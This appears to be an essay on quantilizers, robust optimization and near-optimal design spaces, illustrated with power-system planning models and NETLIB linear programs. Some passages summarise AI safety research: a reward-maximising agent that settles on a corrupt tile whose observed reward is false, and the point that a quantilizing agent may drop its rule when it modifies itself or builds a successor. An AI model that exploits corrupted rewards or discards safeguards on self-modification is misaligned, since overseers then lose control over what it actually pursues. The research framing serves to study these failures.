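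Another alternative is robust choice, which picks the design with the lowest cost under the worst errors the planner allows for. In the 1,000-design example, suppose the planner allows for any modeled cost being up to 16 too low. Adding 16 to every cost leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner still picks an artifact, which now costs 115, while the best sound design costs 116. If the planner instead allows for errors this large only in designs with novel technology, and the five artifacts are the only such designs, the robust choice is a sound design that costs 100. Like shrinkage, robust choice requires information about where errors are likely. A quantilizer doesn't, but it works only if artifacts are rare in the base.

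### When a coin toss beats every fixed choice

If a planner can put a probability on every possible error and cares only about expected cost, a random choice never beats the best fixed one. In *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) found that, with known probabilities, a fixed decision is optimal if the feasible region and the measure of risk are both convex, or if a lottery between two options is never less risky than the safer of the two. Some common measures of risk, such as those that penalize deviations from the average, don't have the second property, and then randomizing can help even though the probabilities are known.

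The case for randomizing is stronger under distributional ambiguity, where the decision-maker doesn't know the probabilities and judges each decision by the worst distribution that seems possible. For any ambiguity-averse risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition, they show how to construct a problem in which a randomized decision is strictly better than every fixed one. In an earlier abstract, Kuhn, Wiesemann and their co-author specify that such a problem has a nonconvex feasible region, such as one where choices must be whole numbers.

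For example, a planner has to build one plant at one of two sites. One site has a ground problem that raises the cost from 100 to 120, but the planner has no idea which. Either fixed choice could cost 120. If the planner tosses a coin, the expected cost is 110 whichever site is bad. If the planner could build half a plant at each site, the cost would be 110 for certain, so the coin is useful only because plants are indivisible. It is also useful only if the planner has no probabilities for which site is bad. A planner who thinks the first site has a 70% chance of being the bad one can build at the second, at an expected cost of 106.

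The coin improves the worst case only if the planner judges the worst case before the toss and the location of the problem can't depend on how the coin lands. After the toss there is a single plant, which costs 100 or 120, so the coin doesn't make the worst plant any cheaper.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study the same issue for AI agents that learn by collecting rewards. In a few "corrupt" states of the environment, the reward that the agent observes is false. Their simplest quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ, so at least a fraction 1 − δ of them pass the threshold. If a fraction k of all states are corrupt, the chance of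 picking a corrupt one is at most k/(1 − δ), and any other pick has a true reward of at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ(1 − k/(1 − δ))

The guaranteed reward is highest at δ = 1 − √k, where it equals (1 − √k)². With k = 0.1%, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the best possible reward. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward or tries to infer the true reward can lose nearly all of it.

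The gain from randomizing depends on where the errors are. Everitt and colleagues note that randomizing would achieve nothing if the environment scattered the corrupt states at random. They compare the agent to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on randomly ordered lists and slow on a few particular orders. Shuffling the list first protects against someone who supplies a bad order on purpose. Nobody places errors on purpose in a planning model, but a search for the lowest cost still ends up at them if they are large enough. Ordinary estimation errors are more like the scattered states, because they are about the same size for every design and unrelated to its true cost. With normally distributed errors of this kind, the exact choice had the lower expected cost.

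Everitt and colleagues also show that it matters what the agent randomizes over. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. Two standard randomized methods choose among actions, so they end up in the corrupt state most of the time. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states ends up there only half the time. Randomizing over strategies can cause the same problem when many that look different all get their reward from one corrupt state. Their general version therefore chooses among strategies that get their reward from separate sets of states. A planner who draws from a hundred near-optimal designs that all depend on the same mistyped price also has this problem, and would have to draw from designs that rely on different technologies.

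They tested the simple agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9. Over 100 runs, a standard learning agent observed rewards of about 0.92, but its true reward was between 0.01 and 0.03. With four good tiles, the quantilizing agents got a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. The standard deviation was above 0.3, because a run that settles on the corrupt tile gets almost no true reward. With one good tile and a threshold of 0.8, the average was only 0.05, although choosing between the two best-looking tiles with equal probability would average 0.45. The experiment illustrates the theory on a problem built to suit it, and even there the result depends heavily on the number of good tiles.

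### Setting the base and the fraction

Demski and Garrabrant find quantilizers appealing in some ways but think they have many shortcomings. They ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error c or decide on an acceptable risk r. Infrastructure planners can partly answer these questions by comparing the forecast and final costs of earlier projects that engineers proposed in the usual way. But the estimate of c will be worst for new technologies, where it matters most. If the planner in the 1,000-design example sets q = 0.1 on the assumption that there are five artifacts when there are actually 50, half of the designs it draws from are artifacts and their average true cost, together with the other half, is 107.6.

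Their other worry about q is that it can be adjusted. Lowering it seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until something fails, perhaps suddenly. In the table for the 1,000 designs, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.01 steadily reduces the average modeled cost from 100.9 to 99.5, while the true cost barely changes at first and then jumps. A planner under pressure to cut costs would see only the modeled cost. Fixing q before running the model would help, as long as nobody can change it afterwards. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep using the rule when it modifies itself or builds a successor. Similarly, a planning office has no special reason to keep the rule when it replaces its software.

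Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Suppose ten regions each choose a supplier with q = 0.1, and one supplier, which engineers would pick 5% of the time, looks cheapest everywhere. Each region then picks it half the time. The chance that all ten pick it rises from about one in 10 trillion under the base distribution to about one in 1,000. If the harm comes from each contract separately, the tenfold bound still holds for the total. If it comes from the whole country depending on one supplier, the expected harm can be 10 billion times the base level. Drawing a complete national plan at once avoids this, but the planner then needs a base distribution over such plans.

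### Which kinds of hidden error suit the rule

A quantilizer's guarantee on true cost has two parts, the average modeled cost of the draw and the greatest hidden harm that the bound allows. A smaller q lowers the first and raises the second. Suppose that modeled costs are spread evenly from 100 to 100 + s, and the average hidden harm under the base is k. The guaranteed average true cost is

100 + sq/2 + k/q

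This is lowest at q = √(2k/s), or at q = 1 if the formula gives a number above 1. With k = 0.08 and a spread of s = 2, the best q is 0.28. With a spread of only 0.1, the best q is 1, so the best guarantee comes from ignoring modeled cost and drawing from the base. The smaller the spread, the less there is to gain by selecting on cost, while the possible harm stays the same.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions about hidden errors. One is that they can be very large. If we know that no design's true cost exceeds its modeled cost by more than 0.3, an exact optimizer's choice can't cost more than 100.3. That is better than the quantilizer's best guarantee of about 100.57 with s = 2. So when the known limit on errors is small enough, the planner should optimize exactly.

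The other assumption is that the model leaves out only harms. Suppose that one in 100 of the engineers' designs keeps an old hydro plant that can restart the grid after a blackout. This ability is worth 50 but the model gives it no value, so the base has an average hidden benefit of 0.5. Because keeping the plant raises the modeled cost, a quantilizer with a small q never picks those designs and loses the whole benefit. The bound on hidden harm doesn't cover this loss. If hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, only a plain draw from the base is certain to do as well on average as the engineers' own designs on everything the model leaves out.

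### Choosing on purpose within the slack

The last objection is that a planner willing to accept a design that costs slightly more than the cheapest should choose it deliberately. Nothing guarantees that bad designs are rare in the base, and if the planner knows what makes a design bad, it is better to check for that than to hope the draw misses it. Among designs within 2% of the lowest cost, for instance, the planner could choose the one with the most spare capacity, or the one with the least technology that nobody has built at scale. If the five artifacts in the 1,000-design example all involve novel technology, a rule against novel technology removes them, and the exact choice among the remaining designs costs 100, compared with 101.2 for the draw.

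This is a strong objection, and it seems decisive where planners can name the danger. It is weaker for dangers that nobody has thought of, because an exact optimizer will choose an artifact if even one passes the checks. If a check catches four of the five artifacts, the exact choice still costs 115, while a random pick from the 100 cheapest designs that pass costs 100.64 on average. The checks and the random draw therefore each cover some of the other's failures.

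A check that uses the same model as the cost estimate can also fail in the same way. If the planner picks the near-optimal design with the highest modeled spare capacity, it will tend to pick one whose spare capacity the model overstates. This is less likely if the planner only requires a minimum spare capacity that many designs can meet.

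## Exact optima sit on their constraints, and small data errors break them

The errors in the examples so far change what a design costs. Errors can also determine whether a design works, for example whether a power system can meet demand on the coldest evening of the year. An exact optimizer is especially vulnerable to these errors because spare capacity costs money, so the cheapest design in a model has no more capacity than the constraints require.

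### Why the cheapest design is at a corner

Suppose a region can build wind farms and gas plants. On a graph with wind capacity on the horizontal axis and gas capacity on the vertical axis, each design is a point. Each gigawatt of wind produces 3 terawatt-hours a year, each gigawatt of gas produces 5, and the region needs 68. The designs that produce exactly 68 form a line that slopes down to the right. The region also has to cover an evening peak of 9.6 gigawatts, when 10% of the wind capacity and 90% of the gas capacity are available in the model. The designs that just cover the peak form a flatter line. Acceptable designs lie on or above both lines.

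A gigawatt of wind costs 100 million a year and a gigawatt of gas costs 300 million, including fuel. Designs with the same total cost also form a line, steeper than the peak line and flatter than the energy line. As this cost line moves toward the origin, the last acceptable point it touches is the corner where the peak and energy lines cross. That design has 6 gigawatts of wind and 10 of gas, and costs 3.6 billion a year. From any other acceptable point on either line, the planner can save money by moving along the line to the corner, replacing gas with wind on the energy line or wind with gas on the peak line.

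Both limits are binding constraints, meaning the design meets them with no margin. In a problem with n variables, at least n constraints bind at every corner, or about 3 million in the European model of Pedersen and colleagues. Many of these are harmless, such as the lower limit of zero on a technology the plan doesn't use.

### Ten limits with no margin

In the model, the corner plan supplies 0.6 gigawatts from wind and 9 from gas during the peak, exactly the 9.6 that the region needs. If only 89% of the gas capacity turns out to be available, the region is 100 megawatts short. If the error is equally likely to go either way, the plan falls short half the time, however small the error is.

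If ten limits bind and each has its own independent, symmetric error, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 2^(−10), or about 99.9%. Errors often share causes, which lowers this chance. If the errors are normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is 91%, and if a single error moves all ten limits the same way, it is 50%. Margins lower it much more. With independent normal errors and a margin of two standard deviations on every limit, the chance is 21%, and with three standard deviations it is 1.3%.

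These probabilities include violations of any size, even a few kilowatts. The size of a violation depends partly on which input is wrong. An error in the peak demand shifts the peak line without changing its slope. *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, a guide from the solver maker Gurobi, explains that an error in a coefficient, such as the availability of gas plants, tilts the line. The same tilt causes a larger shortfall in a design with more gas, because the error is multiplied by the gas capacity.

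### Small errors in 90 published problems

*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) measured such violations on NETLIB, a public library of linear programs, mostly from real applications, that developers use to test solvers. One constraint in the PILOT4 problem requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405. At the optimum reported by the commercial solver CPLEX, one term adds about 104,958 and seven others subtract about 104,935, so the sum just meets the limit. The seven have weights like 8.598819, which look like measurements of physical equipment and are unlikely to be accurate to seven digits. If all seven weights are off by 0.1% in the direction that lowers the sum, it drops by about 105, or about 450% of the limit.

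So many errors are unlikely to all push the constraint toward failure, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1%. The constraint failed in half of the sets, and in 18% of all sets the violation exceeded 150% of the limit. They report a mean violation of 125%, which fits these figures only as an average over the failures.

*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes a test of the whole library that added random errors of 0.01% to every coefficient except those in equality constraints and those that are simple fractions with a denominator of at most 100. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimum for the published data then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its limit. In 6 of those 13, violations exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 they reached 210,000%, according to *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski,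 2012).

Percentages like these can overstate how serious a violation is. The violation of 105 in the PILOT4 constraint is 450% of the limit but only 0.1% of the large terms that cancel. It is serious if the limit is a small reserve that has to remain after two big flows offset each other, but it may not matter if the limit is a bookkeeping rule. The coefficients don't show which it is. The other 77 problems had no violation above 50%, so severe fragility affected about one problem in seven.

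The test also fixed every decision before the errors appeared. Power system operators can run a plant for longer when demand is higher than expected, although they can't build a new one overnight. But MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, another solver maker's guide, notes that small adjustments are sometimes not enough, and the whole solution has to change before it is feasible again.

Some of the fragility comes from how modelers write the problem. A problem is ill-posed if an arbitrarily small change in the data can leave it without a solution, and Ordóñez and Freund (2003) found that 71% of the NETLIB problems are. This can happen simply because a model states the same balance twice, so that changing one digit in one copy makes the two contradict each other. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* (2022) reports that rewriting one NETLIB problem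 in a mathematically equivalent form made it less sensitive to data errors, even though the real system it describes was unchanged.

### Building the margin in

To remedy this, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski apply robust choice to the constraints as well as the cost. The planner accepts only designs that satisfy every constraint for all errors within stated ranges. The version of a constraint that enforces this is called its robust counterpart.

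Suppose that the two availability figures, 10% for wind and 90% for gas, could each be off by 2 percentage points. The worst case is that both are too high, so the robust counterpart of the peak constraint is

(0.10 − 0.02) × wind + (0.90 − 0.02) × gas ≥ 9.6

The cheapest design that meets it, with the energy limit unchanged, has 5.29 gigawatts of wind and 10.43 of gas. It costs 1.6% more than the original optimum and has a margin of about 310 megawatts if the original figures are right. More generally, if coefficient aⱼ could be off by up to δⱼ, a constraint that requires the sum of aⱼxⱼ to be at least b becomes

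Σ aⱼxⱼ − Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≥ b

A. L. Soyster studied this form in 1973. It replaces infinitely many constraints, one for each possible combination of errors, and the problem is still a linear program.

It can be too cautious when there are many independent errors, because they rarely all go the wrong way together. For random errors with standard deviations σⱼ, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use

Σ aⱼxⱼ − Ω √(Σ σⱼ²xⱼ²) ≥ b

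where the planner chooses the safety factor Ω. If the errors are normal, Ω = 5.24 keeps the chance of a violation below one in a million. For a sum of 100 terms, each with an error of one unit, this takes a margin of 52 units. Allowing three units for each term separately takes 300. They recommend this version only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random with a known, light-tailed distribution, which a misplaced decimal point is not.

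Equality constraints need different treatment. No production schedule fixed in advance can match every possible level of demand exactly, so a robust version of "supply equals demand" has no solution unless some variables can be adjusted after demand is known. Rewriting an inequality as an equivalent equality can cause the same problem. Nemirovski gives an inequality that has robust solutions as long as the errors stay below a certain size. When it is rewritten as an equality, with the leftover amount as an extra variable fixed in advance, it has no robust solution, however small the errors are.

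For the fragile NETLIB problems, protecting the design against data errors of 0.1%, ten times larger than those in the test that revealed the fragility, raised the objective value by at most 1%. The robust designs were therefore all within a cost slack of 1%, and exact optimization excluded them because they cost slightly more.

One of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's antenna problems combines 40 rings to send as little signal as possible in unwanted directions. In the model, the optimal design had an unwanted signal of 0.018, on a scale where the main beam is about 1, compared with 0.065 and 0.110 for two robust designs. But when the ring settings were off by as little as 0.1%, the optimal design's unwanted signal was between 97 and 536, while the robust designs hardly changed. The robust designs still worked with errors of 2%, twenty times the error they were designed for.

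### A random draw compared with a deliberate margin

A random design from the near-optimal set usually lies away from the corner, so it has some margin, but the amount of margin and the limit it applies to are random. In the wind and gas example, the designs that cost at most 2% more than the optimum form a small triangle with the optimum at one corner. Only about 4% of this triangle satisfies the robust peak constraint.

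The table compares four ways of choosing, assuming that the two availability errors are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, and that the energy limit is exact.

| Choice | Average extra cost | Chance of falling short at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 0 | 50% |
| Random design within 2% of least cost | 1.3% | 23% |
| Same extra cost, spent on peak margin | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Robust optimum | 1.6% | 0 |

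The random draw roughly halves the risk, but a planner who spends the same money on purpose nearly eliminates it.

Random choice does worse when more limits bind. Suppose a model has ten capacities and ten binding limits, and no other limit cuts off the near-optimal set. A planner who divides the slack equally gives each limit a tenth of the margin it would get from the whole slack. A uniform random draw gives each limit an eleventh on average, but usually divides the slack unevenly. The chance that all ten limits get at least half of an equal share is 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand.

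A random draw still doesn't require the planner to say which numbers are doubtful, but this advantage is smaller than it seems for data errors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski knew nothing about the equipment behind PILOT4, yet they could build designs that withstand such errors just by distrusting every coefficient that isn't a simple fraction. The guarantee covers only errors within the stated ranges and only the constraints in the model.

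### A verified design can still have no margin

Suppose that the kind of verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose checks the wind and gas designs. Its world model puts gas availability at 90%, and the specification requires 9.6 gigawatts at the peak. The design with 6 gigawatts of wind and 10 of gas passes, and the proof is correct. It remains correct when 89% of the gas plants start and some of the region loses power, because it is a proof about a model in which 90% of them do. (The proof might also fail for a trivial reason. The optimum lies exactly on the limit, and rounding can put it slightly on the wrong side.)

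The verifier could instead check the plan against every availability between 88% and 92% for gas and between 8% and 12% for wind. Such a proof is much more useful, and it imposes the same requirement as the robust counterpart. But an exact optimizer then chooses a corner of this stricter problem, which leaves no margin against the worst case in those ranges. If wind availability is 8% and gas availability is 87%, one point below its range, the robust design is about 100 megawatts short.

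Safety properties that the specification leaves out get no such protection. One of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's examples is a support arm built from a fixed weight of thin bars to be as stiff as possible under a given load. The optimal arm is very stiff under exactly that load. Under a different load only 1% as large, it gives way 17 times as much, because the optimizer left out the bars that the main load doesn't need. A verifier that checked only the main load would approve it. Allowing for additional loads of up to 10% of the main one produced an arm that was only 0.24% less stiff under the main load, and hardly less stiff under the worst allowed load.

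Softened selection helps somewhat with omissions like this. A uniform draw from the near-optimal arms would almost certainly put a little material in every possible bar, because arms that leave out a bar take up none of the set's volume. That may be enough to stop the arm from folding, but not necessarily to make it stiff. A quantilizer that draws from engineers' designs keeps their customary bracing more reliably, but because bracing costs money, the draw favors designs without it. With q = 0.1, unbraced designs can become up to ten times as likely as they are among the engineers' proposals.

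Random choice can't help with an error that affects every design in the draw. If only 85% of the gas capacity is available at the peak, every wind and gas design within 2% of the lowest cost falls short, although all of them passed the verifier. A planner who had allowed for 85% could have built a design that met the peak for 2.7% more than the cheapest design.

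## Energy planning models in which tiny costs and solver settings decide the plan

The wind and gas example had only two capacities to vary. Real planning models have many more, and modelers have measured how much each one can vary before the cost rises noticeably. Pedersen and colleagues found ranges of over a terawatt when they allowed the cost to be 10% above the minimum, but much smaller increases also allow very different power systems.

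### What half a percent buys

Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, divided Europe into 100 regions and modeled a full year in two-hour steps, with no carbon emissions allowed. The cheapest design costs 246 billion euros a year. It gets more than half of its electricity from offshore wind, about a quarter from onshore wind and 16% from solar. They then set a slack, a limit on how much more than this a design could cost, and searched for the designs with the least and the most capacity of each technology. Repeating this for eight slacks, three emission targets and individual countries produced 1,968 near-optimal designs.

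At a slack of 0.5%, or 1.2 billion euros a year, onshore wind can vary by about 200 gigawatts in either direction and offshore wind by about 150. Total wind capacity can vary by only about 100 gigawatts, because the two largely replace each other.

With more cost slack, a planner can leave out onshore wind for 4% above the minimum cost, offshore wind for 7.5% or solar for 10%, and batteries are not needed to stay within 10%. But every design within 10% has more than 500 gigawatts of wind, two thirds of the amount in the cheapest design, along with some hydrogen storage and some new transmission capacity. Planners have even more freedom over which country uses which technology. With a 95% cut in emissions, any one country could give up any one generation or storage technology and the total cost would stay within 5% of the minimum if its neighbors made up for it.

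These ranges hold for one technology at a time. The near-optimal set is convex, so it contains a design for every total between a technology's minimum and maximum, but it does not contain one for every combination of totals across technologies. Some designs within 7.5% have no onshore wind and others have no offshore wind, but no design within 10% leaves out both.

Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, report similarly wide ranges using a faster version of Turan and colleagues' method. Their model covers 34 countries in three-hour steps. At a slack of 5%, fixed solar panels range from 184 to 1,290 gigawatts, onshore wind from 236 to 535 gigawatts, and batteries from 0 to 2,336 gigawatt-hours. Gas plants range only from 220 to 366 gigawatts, so total cost is much less sensitive to some capacities than to others.

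### Half a percent against the uncertainty in prices

The 2019 study used a single set of prices. In *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (Neumann and Brown, 2021), the same two modelers varied five prices at once, using ranges from the Danish Energy Agency's optimistic and pessimistic projections. In euros per kilowatt of capacity per year, the ranges were 73 to 109 for onshore wind, 178 to 245 for offshore wind, 36 to 53 for solar, 30 to 125 for batteries and 111 to 259 for hydrogen storage.

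For each set of prices, they solved 101 problems: one for the cheapest design, 70 for the minimum and maximum of seven technology groups at five slack levels, and 30 for pairs of technologies. They did this for 500 sets of prices on a coarse model with 37 regions (50,500 runs) and for 15 of those sets on a finer model with 128 regions (1,515 runs). All the runs together would take about 16 months one after another. They then fitted polynomials to the results to estimate outcomes for prices they hadn't run.

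The cheapest design costs between 160 and 220 billion euros a year, depending on prices. A slack of 0.5% is about 1 billion. Much of the 60 billion spread is common to all designs and doesn't affect their ranking, so a fairer comparison uses a single technology. A design with 600 gigawatts of onshore wind costs 21.6 billion a year more at the top of the onshore price range than at the bottom. That range spans 36 euros per kilowatt, and an error of just 1.6 euros changes the design's cost by as much as the 0.5% slack.

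At nearly any prices within the ranges, some design with 900 gigawatts of wind costs at most 3% more than the cheapest, and designs with less than 600 gigawatts rarely come close. At a slack of 8%, the grid can grow by 30% or triple in size, and solar can, with 90% confidence, be anywhere from 100 to 1,000 gigawatts.

The two studies also differ on which kind of wind power is easier to give up. In 2019, it was onshore wind. In 2021, giving up offshore wind very likely adds at most 4% to the cost, while only a few sets of prices allow a design without onshore wind even if the cost may rise by 8%. Price assumptions probably explain much of the difference. The 2019 inputs made a kilowatt of offshore wind about one and a half times as expensive to build as a kilowatt onshore, while the midpoints of the 2021 ranges make it 2.3 times as expensive per year. A reader of only the 2019 paper could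 have concluded that Europe can easily manage without onshore wind.

### Penny switching and a price that rises with use

In *Cost Uncertainties in Energy System Optimisation Models* (2019), Lopion, Markewitz and colleagues measured penny switching in a model of Germany in 2050 with an 80% cut in carbon dioxide emissions. Offshore turbines in the model cost about twice as much as onshore ones but run for about twice as many hours, so their electricity costs nearly the same.

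At the assumed price of 2,530 euros per kilowatt, the ordinary linear model's plan included 57.1 gigawatts of offshore wind. The plan included 75 gigawatts, the most the model allowed, when the price was 5% lower, and none when it was 10% higher. The paper gives a range of plus or minus 29% for that price, so the linear model's results don't show whether Germany should have any offshore wind.

The remedy in the paper is to replace each technology's single price with a range and to assume that the cheapest projects come first. If C₀ is the average price, s the relative half-width of the range, x the installed capacity and x_max the most that the model allows, the next unit costs

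C₀ [(1 − s) + 2s · x/x_max]

Here the lower limit on capacity is zero. Adding up the units gives a total cost with an x² term, so the problem becomes a quadratic program, which the common commercial solvers can also handle.

In the example, technologies A and B have prices of 50.00 and 50.01 and a range of 10%, and each can supply the whole demand. The cost of the next unit from A starts at 45 and rises to 55 as A supplies more, and the cost for B starts at almost the same level. The cheapest plan now takes 50.05% from A and the rest from B. If the price of A rises by two cents, its share falls to 49.95%, whereas the linear model switched entirely to B.

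Lopion and colleagues saw the same change in the German model. The linear version built no rooftop solar panels because open-field panels are slightly cheaper, while the quadratic version built similar amounts of both. Open-field panels cost 720 euros per kilowatt, give or take 11%, and rooftop panels cost 880, give or take 14%. On investment costs alone, the cheapest roofs therefore become competitive once 73% of the allowed open-field capacity is in use. The quadratic model also built more onshore wind, and a 10% change in the offshore price changed offshore wind capacity by at most 3.7 gigawatts.

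The quadratic version took 2.04 times as long to solve as the linear one. Across other models and settings the factor ranged from 0.43 to 3.68, with an average of 2.29, and it was higher for runs that followed a transition over several decades. Solving the quadratic version takes much less time than solving the linear model hundreds of times with different prices.

But the method changes the meaning of the price range. A range can describe differences between projects, such as the 80 onshore wind projects in the paper that cost between 857 and 1,613 euros per kilowatt. Building the cheapest first then makes sense. A range can also reflect uncertainty about a single price that applies to every project, in which case the first units aren't cheaper than the rest. With A and B, the quadratic model puts the average price of the mixed plan at 47.50, which is 5% too low if every unit costs about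 50. Lopion and colleagues acknowledge that their modeled costs are systematically lower and that the chosen ranges and capacity limits affect the mix. They also call the quadratic results more realistic because those follow current German investment trends, but that is weak evidence about which mix would be cheaper to build.

The quadratic model is still an exact optimizer. It removes the near-tie by adding curvature to the cost, and it returns the same mixture every time.

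### Charging and discharging at the same time

A minimum renewable share can lead a model to charge and discharge the same store in the same hour, a modeling artifact that wastes electricity (Kittel and Schill, 2022, *Renewable energy targets and unintended storage cycling*).

Suppose a model requires renewable generation over the year to equal at least 80% of demand. In one windy hour, demand is 100 megawatt-hours and the wind and solar plants could produce more than that. Storage loses 20% of the electricity that passes through it.

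1. Without storage, the plants generate 100 megawatt-hours and the operator curtails the surplus, which means switching off some of the plants.
2. The plants now generate 102 instead. Of these, 92 go straight to consumers and 10 go into the store.
3. In the same hour, the store gives back 8, so consumers still get 100.
4. The remaining 2 megawatt-hours are lost as heat, but the renewable target counts all 102.

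Cycling the store adds 2 megawatt-hours that count toward the target for only the small cost of running it, which lowers the modeled cost because the target would otherwise require more wind or solar plants. Electricity can also enter the store in one hour and be wasted in another, but about 96% of the unintended storage use in Kittel and Schill's results took place within a single hour.

Whether this pays depends on which generators must make up for the storage losses under the target. Kittel and Schill compared twelve ways of writing the target in a small model loosely based on Germany, with wind, solar, coal, gas and one kind of storage. The table gives the results for an 80% target.

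| Storage losses that renewables must cover | Gain toward the target from 2 MWh of losses | Unintended cycling | Carbon dioxide emissions compared with covering all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 MWh | Yes | 25% higher |
| 80%, the same share as the target | 0.4 MWh | Yes, in the most hours | 6% higher |
| All | 0 | No | – |

The emissions rise because wasted electricity takes the place of new wind farms. The models with cycling built less wind capacity, less storage energy capacity and slightly more solar, and they burned more coal in hours with little wind. Not all of this comes from the cycling, because the target is also weaker if renewables don't have to cover the losses. The emission figures combine both effects.

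Prices changed too. In these models, the price in an hour is the cost of serving one more unit of demand. When the target is a share of demand, the price can become negative in windy hours, because using more electricity then helps to meet the target. Cycling occurs only in these hours of surplus and low prices, and it changes the estimated distribution of prices over the year, which could mislead someone using the model to judge whether a store would recover its costs.

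Modelers confirmed to Kittel and Schill that the artifact had occurred in 15 of the 21 European models they surveyed, though it may not have affected published results. Kittel and Schill prefer to fix it by making renewables cover all storage losses. This slightly overshoots the renewable target, so a system built for 80% reaches 81.16% when the losses are shared out proportionately. A carbon price or an emissions cap also works, as long as running the storage costs something. Whole-number variables that forbid charging and discharging in the same hour work less well, because the model could still charge in one hour and discharge in the next.

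Raising the running cost of storage can also stop the cycling, but Kittel and Schill advise against it. In the example, the store handles 18 megawatt-hours, 10 in and 8 out, to gain 2. If μ is the cost of meeting the target with one more megawatt-hour from new plants, cycling saves money until the running cost exceeds μ/9 per megawatt-hour handled, or μ/45 if renewables must cover 80% of the losses. If μ is 45 euros, these thresholds are 5 euros and 1 euro. Kittel and Schill found that the required costs were well above those of existing stores, and costs that high would make the model build too little storage.

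This artifact comes from a badly written constraint and substantially lowers the modeled cost. Choosing at random among the near-optimal designs wouldn't remove it, because they all meet the same constraint. Drawing uniformly from complete designs, including their hourly schedules, would make it worse. Schedules in which a store never charges and discharges in the same hour have zero volume in the set, so in a random schedule the store would almost certainly do both in every hour. To avoid this, a planner would have to draw only the capacities and then optimize the operation exactly.

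### When the solver's accuracy is coarser than the cost difference

Storage can also cycle without a renewable target. If wind, solar and storage all cost nothing to run, curtailing surplus power has the same modeled cost as wasting it by cycling storage. The two options tie exactly, so the amount of cycling depends on the solver's algorithm.

A small running cost breaks the tie between switching off surplus generation and wasting it in storage. Neumann and Brown's 2019 model lets a store charge and discharge at once, because forbidding it would make the problem much harder to solve, and it assigns no running cost to batteries or hydrogen storage. Solar power has a running cost of 0.01 euros per megawatt-hour. The paper doesn't explain this cost, but it makes switching off a solar panel cheaper than wasting its output. Run-of-river hydropower has no running cost, so the tie remains there.

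Parzen and colleagues tested small variable costs as a remedy for unintended cycling in 124 simulations and found that the remedy fails if the solver's accuracy is too loose. In the European model, the system costs 246 billion euros, so a solver that stops when its relative error in total cost is below one in a million could be off by up to 246,000 euros. At 0.01 euros per megawatt-hour, that is the variable cost of 24.6 terawatt-hours of solar power. The solver could therefore report a plan as optimal even if it wasted about 5% of the year's solar output. With an accuracy of one in 100 million, the waste would be at most about 0.25 terawatt-hours.

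Modelers can respond by raising the token cost or tightening the solver's tolerance. A tighter tolerance takes longer to compute, and the solver may not be able to reach it if the model contains both very large and very small numbers. A higher cost eventually changes the plan. If a cost of 0.01 is too small to affect the solver's choice and a cost of 5 changes how much storage the model builds, the modeler has to look for a value in between and check that the plan doesn't depend on the exact value chosen.

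Numerical accuracy also matters when mapping the near-optimal set. Hajikazemi and Steinke's method tracks the corners of a shape that encloses the set. One library, using ordinary rounded arithmetic, found only 16,641 of 138,817 corners by the end of the run. From the 89th step on, it often underestimated how much of the set remained unexplored, by up to 0.33 percentage points, which could make a search stop too early. Another library that also used rounded arithmetic agreed almost perfectly with an exact calculation, so the problem was the first library's implementation rather than rounding itself.

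### Random noise in the prices

PyPSA-Eur, the open European model that Neumann and Brown used, also has an option, noisy_costs, that breaks ties at random. According to the documentation, it adds a random number between 0.009 and 0.011 to the running cost of each generator, and one between 0.09 and 0.11 to the capital cost of each power line and link. Two otherwise identical generators then have slightly different costs, and the optimum is almost certainly unique.

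The noise makes the choice random only when running costs are tied or differ by a fraction of a cent per megawatt-hour. It can change the difference between two generators' running costs by at most 0.002 euros per megawatt-hour, while electricity in Neumann and Brown's cheapest design costs 78.4 on average. If A costs 50.00 to run and B costs 50.01, A is chosen whatever the noise. If both cost exactly 50, the plan uses all A or all B with equal probability, but never a mixture. Fixing the random seed gives the same plan every time.

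Noise of this size makes the solver's answer unique, but the model still returns a design whose modeled cost is within a few thousandths of a percent of the lowest. If a price is wrong by 10%, the noise has practically no effect on how far the optimizer exploits the error. The noise might not even settle ties reliably, because a solver accurate to one part in a million on a system costing 246 billion euros can ignore a difference of 0.002 euros per megawatt-hour on up to 123 terawatt-hours.

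Larger noise would be a real form of randomized selection. A planner could draw each price from its whole uncertainty range, solve the model once and build the result. Each of the 500 sets of prices in Neumann and Brown's later study is in effect such a draw, although they used the sets to map the possibilities, not to pick a plan. A draw like this would choose A or B with nearly equal probability, which is reasonable when their costs differ by a cent.

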